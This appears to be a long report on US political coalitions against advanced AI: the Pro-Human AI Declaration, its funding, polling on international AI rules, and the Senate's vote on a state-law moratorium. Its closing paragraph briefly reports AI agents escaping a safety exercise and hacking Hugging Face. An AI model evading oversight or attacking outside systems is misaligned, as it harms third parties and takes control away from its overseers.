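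L'Indipendente complained that the appeal could distract from real problems in favour of a future that seemed extremely remote. The claim of remoteness has become harder to defend. By September 2026 AI companies were releasing models that they admitted they might not be able to control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The complaint about distraction would hold even if superintelligence were close, because politicians have limited time. But the Vatican drafters covered surveillance, unemployment and environmental damage in the same text as superintelligence. The institute has also worked on present harms since, joining Florida's state agencies in March 2026 in a project to train crisis counsellors and collect reports about harmful companion chatbots.

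A related suspicion is that warnings about superhuman machines help companies advertise. Tegmark conceded to O'Brien that much of AI was overhyped, but said the technology had still advanced faster in four years than most people had predicted.

### What came of it

The institute made a similar appeal in March 2023, when it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, according to The Guardian's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor* (2023). No major company paused, and Musk was founding his own AI company at the time. The 2023 letter set a clear threshold and a time limit, so its failure was easy to see. The 2025 statement has neither, so companies have no deadline to ignore, but it is harder to tell whether they are complying.

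At the launch, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, and that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Democratic representative Don Beyer urged policymakers to consider the danger the signatories had raised.

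Almost a year later, on 3 September 2026, Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. His bill goes further than the statement, which would eventually allow superintelligence. Sanders had discussed the statement with three of its signatories in April, so it may well have influenced him, but he had his own reasons for distrusting AI companies.

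The companies continued their work, and OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. But some people who build such models had begun to ask for outside help. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a letter in which they asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, without explaining how. By mid-September, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026), AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown while Trump wanted to accelerate. Competition and the growing power of their own models probably influenced the executives more than the petition, which they had declined to sign.

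## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and its coalition

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March 2026. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and Johnnie Moore, who had all signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, also signed the Declaration. Unlike the Statement, it was also signed by trade unions, religious associations, parents' groups and think tanks as organisations. These groups have members and lobbyists, and can keep pressing legislators long after celebrities lose interest. One of the principles repeats the Statement's ban on superintelligence almost word for word. Most of the others concern children, jobs, privacy and the legal duties of AI companies.

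### Recruiting in private

Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, began with individual conversations. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said her union had spent months talking to him and found that the two organisations already thought alike (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). She helped draft the declaration. The institute also tried out the idea at a smaller "proof-of-concept" meeting in Manhattan, to which Tegmark invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*.

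About 90 people then gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the event's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January. Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. This probably helped attendance. A union official might have stayed home after seeing the conservative Heritage Foundation on a guest list, and so might a Heritage researcher after seeing the American Civil Liberties Union.

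The participants met under the Chatham House rule, like the guests at the Vatican's Minerva Dialogues, but the event page lists about a hundred names. They include people from Heritage, the ACLU, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. The list also includes Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

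The institute deliberately kept the large AI companies out. In 2017, by contrast, it invited more than 100 technology leaders to a conference at Asilomar in California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on the future of AI, told Nguyen that companies' views usually dominate such meetings because companies have so much money and influence. Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president, added that former colleagues now ran corporations that were racing one another with the US government's backing. The event page does list the heads of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI.

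Aguirre opened the meeting by asking for a declaration by the end of it, according to Richardson in *Keep the Future Human*. Participants discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power or erode freedom and privacy, and what it would do to human dignity. But the institute had already written the preamble, and Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes a text that came out of several earlier workshops and that the New Orleans meeting ratified.

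Of those present, 94% approved even the least popular principle. Asking about each principle separately is a sensible way to build such a coalition, because the convenor learns which demands would drive someone away. It also gives the convenor considerable power, because participants can only approve or reject the principles they are given.

### What the signatories ask for

More than 40 organisations backed the text at its release, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. Besides the teachers' union and Progressive Democrats of America, they included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Johnnie Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that works on marriage and children. The institute at first told journalists that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions,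 had signed. It later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

The January text has five headings:

| Heading | Main demands | Could one country do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown; outside review before development | Only in part, because a company abroad could build the same system |
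| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight; widely shared prosperity; democratic support for major changes to work and society | Mostly |
| Protecting the human experience | No chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment; safety tests before chatbots go on sale; labels on AI-made content | Yes |
| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data; protection of speech and religious practice | Yes |
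| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases; independent safety standards | Yes, for companies that do business there |

The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not mention a treaty or other countries. This hardly matters for most of its principles. For example, a state legislature can require labels on AI-made pictures whatever China does, and foreign companies that want customers in that state have to label their pictures too.

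The first heading is different, because a superintelligence built abroad could be just as dangerous to Americans as one built at home. It also includes the principle that nobody should design AI so that it can control weapons of mass destruction, which only works if every nuclear power follows it. Presidents Biden and Xi took a small step in this direction in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they did not sign a treaty.

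The Future of Life Institute has its own plans for international AI governance. In May 2026 it published a roadmap, *A Better Path*, which proposes controls on computing power to prevent superintelligence while leaving other AI development free. In announcing it, the institute listed questions that the declaration had left open, including what a "viable international coordination path" would look like. Donline (2026), a blog that had signed the declaration, reposted the announcement. The institute also runs a separate project to promote a global AI agreement. A teachers' union or family think tank that signed the declaration did not endorse the roadmap or the project by signing.

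### What the drafters left out

The declaration's most useful omission was probably China, because leaving it out let Sanders and Bannon support the same principles without settling their dispute over how to deal with Beijing.

Richardson reports that participants in New Orleans also talked about trade unions as a counterweight to powerful technology companies. In the January text, this became a principle that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. The text includes no right for workers to bargain over AI and no tax to fund the sharing. A socialist and a free-market conservative can both accept "shared broadly", since the socialist may take it to mean redistribution and the conservative may take it to mean cheap goods and new businesses.

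Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) only "agree with the spirit" of its principles, which also made it easier to join. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed that spirit in a supplement on the declaration's website and added demands on labour, copyright and civil rights that the common text lacks. It could therefore join without telling union members that the text was good enough, and the conservatives did not have to sign its additions.

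Child protection is an example of a popular principle that may require an unpopular law. The signatories agree that companies must not exploit children, but to apply this principle, a company first has to find out which of its users are children. That may mean asking everyone for identification, which people on both the left and the right oppose as a threat to privacy. The January text does not address this problem.

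Omissions from the declaration do not always reflect disagreement. Allen told Nguyen that the group had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control autonomous lethal weapons. But the January text, which covers weapons of mass destruction, has no principle on autonomous weapons in general, although diplomats have worked on them longer than on any other AI subject.

### Why a teachers' union and a family think tank agree

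The principle on children and chatbots is a good example of the kind of agreement Sunstein described. Michael Toscano, who directs the Institute for Family Studies' work on technology, wants AI to serve "the good of the family". In Hardin's announcement, Toscano accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant humans and their families. On this view, a chatbot that a lonely child comes to love takes a place that belongs to parents, siblings and friends.

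Weingarten came to the subject through schools. The American Federation of Teachers had its own "common sense guardrails" for AI in the classroom before it knew of the institute's work. Weingarten also joined for tactical reasons. The union could have pushed for child safety alone, but Weingarten thought legislators would be more nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives demanded the same thing.

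The union and the think tank would both support a law against companion chatbots that manipulate twelve-year-olds. But the principle does not settle whether a public school should use a friendly AI tutor that remembers each pupil's worries. The union might accept the tutor if teachers supervised it and the company protected the data. The think tank might say that parents should decide, or that no machine should have that role.

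Supporters also advertise the declaration differently to different audiences. The campaign group Ekō wants a million signatures on its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, to deliver to policymakers and company executives around the world. The petition opens by attacking "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and argues that AI belongs to everyone because humanity's collective knowledge went into it. A conservative who signed to defend the family might well reject that claim, but would still be supporting the same principles.

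### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought the coalition to Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly. By the institute's count, more than 650 people attended. The aim was to get Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Unlike the secret New Orleans meeting, the Assembly was meant to show its speakers together in public.

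The announced speakers included Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then left Anthropic over safety fears, Axios reported. The programme also included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee; Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House; Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals.

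The speakers' demands differed much more than their complaints about AI companies. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, Curi reported. He again called for a treaty with China, and Bannon repeated his call for a quarantine. Weingarten told Axios before the event that politicians should make safety as important as innovation. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children on social media as well as from AI, and opposed passing a bad AI law as part of a bargain. Of these four, only Sanders asked for an international agreement.

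The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan reported. Her support for a pause did not necessarily extend to a treaty. She may have been responding to the Assembly, but Washington was already discussing the subject. Sanders had held a Senate briefing on AI dangers the week before, and over the weekend some of the industry's most powerful leaders had endorsed slowing down.

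### A second coalition with a similar name

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which also launched on 15 September, is a separate organisation with its own chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, though it is easy to confuse with the declaration's signatories. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and campaigning. Project Liberty is the businessman Frank McCourt's initiative to give people more control over their data. McCourt and Aguirre are among the Coalition's five co-founders.

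The Pro-Human AI Coalition is set up to do continuing work, whereas a union or church can sign the declaration and do nothing more. The Coalition's members include the Atlantic Council, AI Safety Asia and an AI governance group at Oxford. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. None of these five is a church or a trade union, so the Coalition's leadership is politically narrower than the group that signed the declaration.

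It is more international, though, with members on four continents. One of its five lines of work is helping "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, coordinate their AI strategies. Another covers international, federal and state policy. The other three are designing safer AI systems, creating demand for them and finding messages that persuade people to act.

Working with middle powers makes some sense for anyone who wants a treaty. These countries have little of the world's AI computing power, but they have most of the votes at the United Nations, and some control things the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A group of such countries could draft an agreement and offer it to Washington and Beijing. But so far the Coalition has promised only to coordinate "strategies for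 pro-human AI", which could equally mean joint purchases of European software.

### One convenor and its money

The Future of Life Institute chose the guests in New Orleans, wrote the preamble, published the declaration, released a favourable poll with it and organised the Assembly. Twelve of the roughly one hundred people on the New Orleans event page worked for the institute. The institute also launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which could spend up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates.

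The Future of Life Institute also funds some of its allies. Its *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records a grant of $550,000 to Toscano's think tank for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". Its *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that also signed. Both projects appear in its *2025 Grants*, so the support began before the New Orleans meeting. Two other organisations with people in New Orleans, AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, had announced a project supported by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. They planned to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for dealing with AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

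While the coalition was forming, religious groups could also apply for $30,000 to $300,000 each under *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges*. The deadline was 2 February 2026, five days after the New Orleans meeting ended.

These grants do not show that anyone signed for money. A think tank devoted to family life would surely have worried about children and chatbots without a grant, and funders normally look for people who already agree with them. But an organisation that depends on a grant has a reason not to criticise the funder in public. The grants also make it harder to tell how much of the coalition would have formed without the institute. The big unions are the best evidence that some of it would have, since they are funded by their members' dues.

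The coalition's teachers' union has a different conflict of interest. Companies were kept out of the New Orleans meeting, but Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund a $23 million academy that the union announced in July 2025 to train teachers in AI.

The institute depends heavily on one gift. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a conservative website that tracks political funding. According to Bitcoinhaber's *Vitalik Buterin Challenges Future of Life Institute's New Direction*, Buterin has since objected that the institute now puts lobbying for regulation ahead of research and education, which he thinks could provoke a backlash. A donor cannot take back a gift, so his criticism does not threaten the institute's budget for now. But if its money ran out or its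 priorities changed, the signatories would have no other obvious convenor that both Bannon's allies and Sanders's would trust.

Allen told the New Orleans group that nobody could "engineer" a pro-human movement with money, media or anything else, and that a declaration could at best inspire one.

### The Humans First quarrel

Allen soon took part in an attempt to build such a movement. In March 2026 he appeared in a New York church hall at a meeting of Humans First, a group meant to unite left and right against the technology companies. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, a former activist in the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. Both men had been in New Orleans. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the attempt to unite left and right was over a month later. Humans First continued with a conservative public face and released a letter calling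 for careful regulation of AI.

The group had already drawn suspicion from both right and left. The Examiner asked whether the group's conservative leader was, knowingly or not, fronting a campaign that effective altruists had started. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear that AI could cause human extinction. On the left, Spitfire News complained that the group's social media featured Trump supporters throughout, while its organisers in Manhattan mostly avoided divisive subjects such as age checks.

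Signing the declaration was much easier for the signatories than running an organisation together. A working group has to choose a spokesperson, decide which bills to support and answer for its members' other opinions, none of which the declaration required.

### What has changed since March 2026

By 5 December 2026 the coalition had grown to 313 organisations and 908 individuals, according to the declaration's website. The individuals included Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division. The institute had excluded companies like Microsoft from the drafting but let their executives sign. The Assembly put a socialist senator, a Republican senator, an archbishop and Trump's former strategist on the same programme, a combination that would have been unlikely a few years earlier.

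Laws that exist because of the declaration are much harder to find. Some of its principles were already law in places. In October 2025, three months before the New Orleans meeting, California enacted a law requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill requiring a parent's permission for children to have accounts with such chatbots. Members of Humans First went to the office of the House speaker, Daniel Perez, to demand a vote on the bill, which the state senate had passed. Perez said the House would not take it up.

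## What surveys show about voters of both parties

Most Republicans and most Democrats want stricter AI rules in the United States, but they agree much less about setting those rules jointly with other countries. Leaders who call for an AI treaty therefore share their voters' worries, but often propose more than those voters have said they want.

In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters what AI regulation should put first. Protecting the public, even if that slowed innovation, was the choice of 80% of all voters and 77% of Republicans. But the same voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries or act alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting alone.

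### Three questions about international rules

Two other surveys asked about international rules and reported the results by party. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which studies what people think of a policy after they have heard both sides, asked about autonomous weapons (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter AI regulation, asked about safety standards for advanced AI (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026).

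| Sponsor | Date and sample | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | 30 July to 7 August 2025, 1,202 adults | Should the US work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it? | 74% in favour | 77% | 75% |
| Fox News | 15 to 18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Should the US "coordinate AI regulations with other countries or should it act independently"? | 51% coordinate | About 60% | About 40% |
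| AIPI | 10 to 11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Support or oppose the US "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI"? | 55% support | 55% | 49% |

Only the Maryland question was about a treaty. Coordinated regulations and shared standards could be voluntary, so a voter who supports them may not want a binding agreement.

The Maryland result is the most encouraging for people who want a treaty. Support was almost as high in the most Republican states (71%) as in the most Democratic ones (76%), and a treaty needs votes from both to reach a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Respondents also accepted an international agency with the power to enforce the ban, which people who fear world government would probably like least about a treaty.

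Respondents answered after reading a briefing and judging arguments that experts from both sides had checked. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that autonomous weapons might spare civilians and that enemies could gain an advantage by using them. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, such as the risk of weapons getting out of control. This method shows what people may conclude after a fair hearing, but treaties seldom get a fair hearing in practice. The 2012 campaign against the UN disability convention, for example, did not give parents a balanced briefing. Support for the weapons treaty had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%.

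The result supports Pope Francis's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons better than his call for a general AI treaty. People can easily imagine a machine that chooses whom to kill, and object to it, while a limit on training frontier models is much more abstract.

In AIPI's survey, support for shared standards differed more by education than by party. 64% of people with a college degree supported them, compared with 49% of people without one. Independents were more favourable (60%) than Democrats. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour, 33% were opposed and the rest were unsure. AIPI broke its results down by sex, race, age, education and past vote, but not by religion, so the survey cannot show whether evangelicals are more suspicious of international standards than other Republicans are.

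### How the wording changes the Republican answer

The Fox News and AIPI surveys took place less than a month apart, but their results for Republicans differ. Almost everyone in the Fox News survey chose one of the two answers, so a fair comparison has to leave out the AIPI respondents who were unsure. Of the remaining Republicans, 60% (49 out of every 82) supported international standards, compared with about 40% of Republicans in the Fox News survey who chose coordination. Among Democrats, the figures were 66% in the AIPI survey and about 60% in the Fox News survey. The gap between the parties was about 20 points in the Fox News survey and 6 in the AIPI survey.

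AIPI found more support than Fox News, even though only AIPI mentioned China. It told respondents that, according to opponents, agreements could hold back American developers and give foreign governments influence over US companies while China carried on without restrictions. But it also compared the standards to existing agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and gave the supporters' argument that coordinating with allies would make the standards work better. Fox News offered acting independently as the alternative, which appeals to people who value national sovereignty, while AIPI's respondents could only support or oppose the standards.

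The two samples and interviewing methods also differed, so we can't tell how much each phrase contributed. Still, the comparison suggests that many Republicans can accept cooperation on safety when it resembles agreements they already know, but dislike it when it sounds like a loss of independence. Neither question mentioned the United Nations, and mentioning it would probably have lowered Republican support.

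Naming Trump may raise Republican support for AI testing. In May 2026, the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation told about 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for federal tests of advanced AI before release, and 77% supported the plan (ARI 2026). A month later, AIPI asked about similar tests without naming Trump and included the critics' case, and 65% of Republicans were in favour. Support was lower among Democrats (56%), who had less reason to trust the Trump administration. If Trump's name explains part of the gap between the two Republican results, a treaty he negotiated would start with more Republican support than the same treaty negotiated by a Democratic president.

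### What happens when a question mentions China

An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested the argument about China more cleanly by asking the same people the same question twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, and 33% did after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The argument changed some minds, but two thirds of the respondents still did not prefer those policies.

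More recent surveys disagree about what Americans would give up to stay ahead:

- In December 2025 eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to keep ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*).
- In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans were for regulation than against it, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*.
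- In September 2026, 63% of respondents in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, as Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

These results may be compatible. "Stricter rules" need not slow anyone down much, so a voter can favour them and still hope that America stays ahead. Agreeing to slow down means accepting that America might fall behind. Many Americans also thought the country had already lost its lead. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 36% of adults said China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% said the United States was. Among Republicans, 17% thought America was ahead, compared with 9% of Democrats.

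The pollsters asked only about the United States holding back alone. Trump voters who reject that might still accept a pause that also applied to Chinese laboratories.

America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. The figure was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. Only 4% of Americans trusted it a great deal. Bernie Sanders, who wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, therefore has to overcome distrust among voters of both parties.

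But distrust does not rule out a treaty. Americans had little trust in the Soviet government in 1988, when the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles. That treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. An AI treaty with strong inspections might win over some people who distrust China, but a pollster would have to describe the inspections in the question to find out.

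Steve Bannon's preference for cutting China off is closer to what voters already support. In AIPI's survey, 64% backed controls on exports of AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, including 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. A voter can support both these controls and a treaty.

### Polls commissioned by campaigners

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with each of its two main texts. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans in the October 2025 poll thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the poll published in March 2026, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit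 children through emotional attachment to chatbots. Neither poll announcement includes a figure for support for a treaty.

A statement about humanity remaining in control is easy to agree with because it mentions no trade-offs. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, so survey researchers often have them choose between two positions instead. The 83% shows that few people object to the principle, but not how many would accept slower medical research or inspectors in American data centres to uphold it.

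Max Tegmark overstated the October figures when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%. But the remainder includes anyone who had no opinion, and perhaps some people who want America to race under government supervision.

The earlier 64% figure is more believable because surveys by organisations that do not campaign on AI found similar worries a year later. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). That month,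 more than half of US voters also opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AIPI asked the same voters twice about temporarily banning any AI system more powerful than those that already existed. The alternative was first no regulation of AI, and then mandatory safety measures against extreme risks, such as AI that helps with biological weapons or evades human control.

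| Alternative to the ban | All for the ban | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| Compulsory safety measures | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |

Support fell by two thirds in both parties although the ban had not changed. A campaigner could accurately quote only the first result to claim that most Republicans want to outlaw more powerful AI, and an AI company could accurately quote only the second to claim that hardly anyone does. AIPI deserves some credit for publishing both results together, since the second is awkward for anyone who wants a ban.

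The second result is probably the better guide to what people want, because Congress has options between a ban and doing nothing. It also fits other surveys. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

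Voters may still support the Statement on Superintelligence. AIPI's ban would have covered every model stronger than those of June 2026, including many that nobody would call superintelligent. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. That figure is probably too high, because respondents were again asked to agree or disagree with a statement, but the condition they were asked about is very close to the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

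### How much AI mattered in the 2026 election

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same question as being about "AI data centers", a narrower subject. The result may not show support for a treaty, because a voter angry about the construction of a local data centre could have given that answer without having any opinion on superintelligence.

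Many voters seem to have had such local reasons. According to Reason, their main concern about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit polls that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community. Town councils can refuse building permits, and state regulators can make data centres pay more for power, without an international agreement. A treaty banning superintelligence might not stop any data centres from being built, since companies also use them to run ordinary AI services. Voters who wanted more data centres could also have called them a major factor.

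The 56% is also a poor measure of how AI ranks among other issues. In an NBC poll the month before the election, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue. Both figures can be true because a voter can name only one top issue but can call many things a major factor. Reason points out that the largest group in the October poll named the cost of living, and that anger about data centres is partly anger about prices.

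AI may matter more in later elections, as 74% of AIPI's respondents expected, including 69% of Republicans. If the Fox News figures are right, a Republican senator who opposes international AI rules agrees, for now, with about six in ten of the party's voters. A senator who supported a treaty could cite the Maryland survey, but might hear much more from the treaty's opponents than from its supporters.

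## The United States Congress

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote is the clearest win so far for the alliance of left and right against the AI companies, but it concerned only who may regulate AI inside the United States. Few members of Congress have called for an agreement with other countries, and almost all who have are Democrats.

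### How the moratorium lost

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. The House of Representatives had already approved it as part of President Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Republicans could pass that bill in the Senate by a simple majority, without Democratic votes, but they had only 53 seats and could lose only three of their own senators.

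Budget bills of this kind may contain only measures that affect federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of funding. The first Senate version involved $500 million of new money from a broadband programme (Reason, *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). States that enforced their own AI laws would have risked losing federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

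The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it. Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

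Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and other Republicans wrote to the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, to object to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. According to *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*, their reasons varied but included the concern that it would automatically curtail existing state laws. Blackburn was defending a 2024 Tennessee law that protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation, which matters to Nashville's musicians. Hawley has long attacked large technology companies, while Paul objects to federal power in general. Republicans also complained about deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) and lost jobs. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill in the House if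 the moratorium stayed in it.

Cruz nearly saved the measure by offering Blackburn a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Section 230 is the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing the amendment that removed the moratorium. Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, supported them.

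Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted no, so Cruz must have voted to delete a measure he had written. The 99 votes overstate how much senators agreed. The handful of Republicans who objected earlier had already decided the outcome, and once the compromise had failed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it.

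Their victory also required less agreement than writing a federal AI law together would have, because they didn't have to settle what a law should contain. Blackburn wanted to protect singers and children, and Paul wanted to limit Washington's power, but both only had to vote no.

### What became of later attempts

Trump called for preemption again in the autumn of 2025, The Independent reported, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In December he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress. In March 2026 he asked Congress for a federal framework that would replace state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026).

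By then, supporters of preemption were offering more in return for it. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years as part of a federal framework. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing an override of state laws along with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

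Many campaigners rejected that exchange. On 16 September, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for mandatory federal safety standards and independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. They cited incidents over the summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. Axios reported that in the best-known case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Such agents can cause damage in any country, but the demands in the letter's main text are all domestic.

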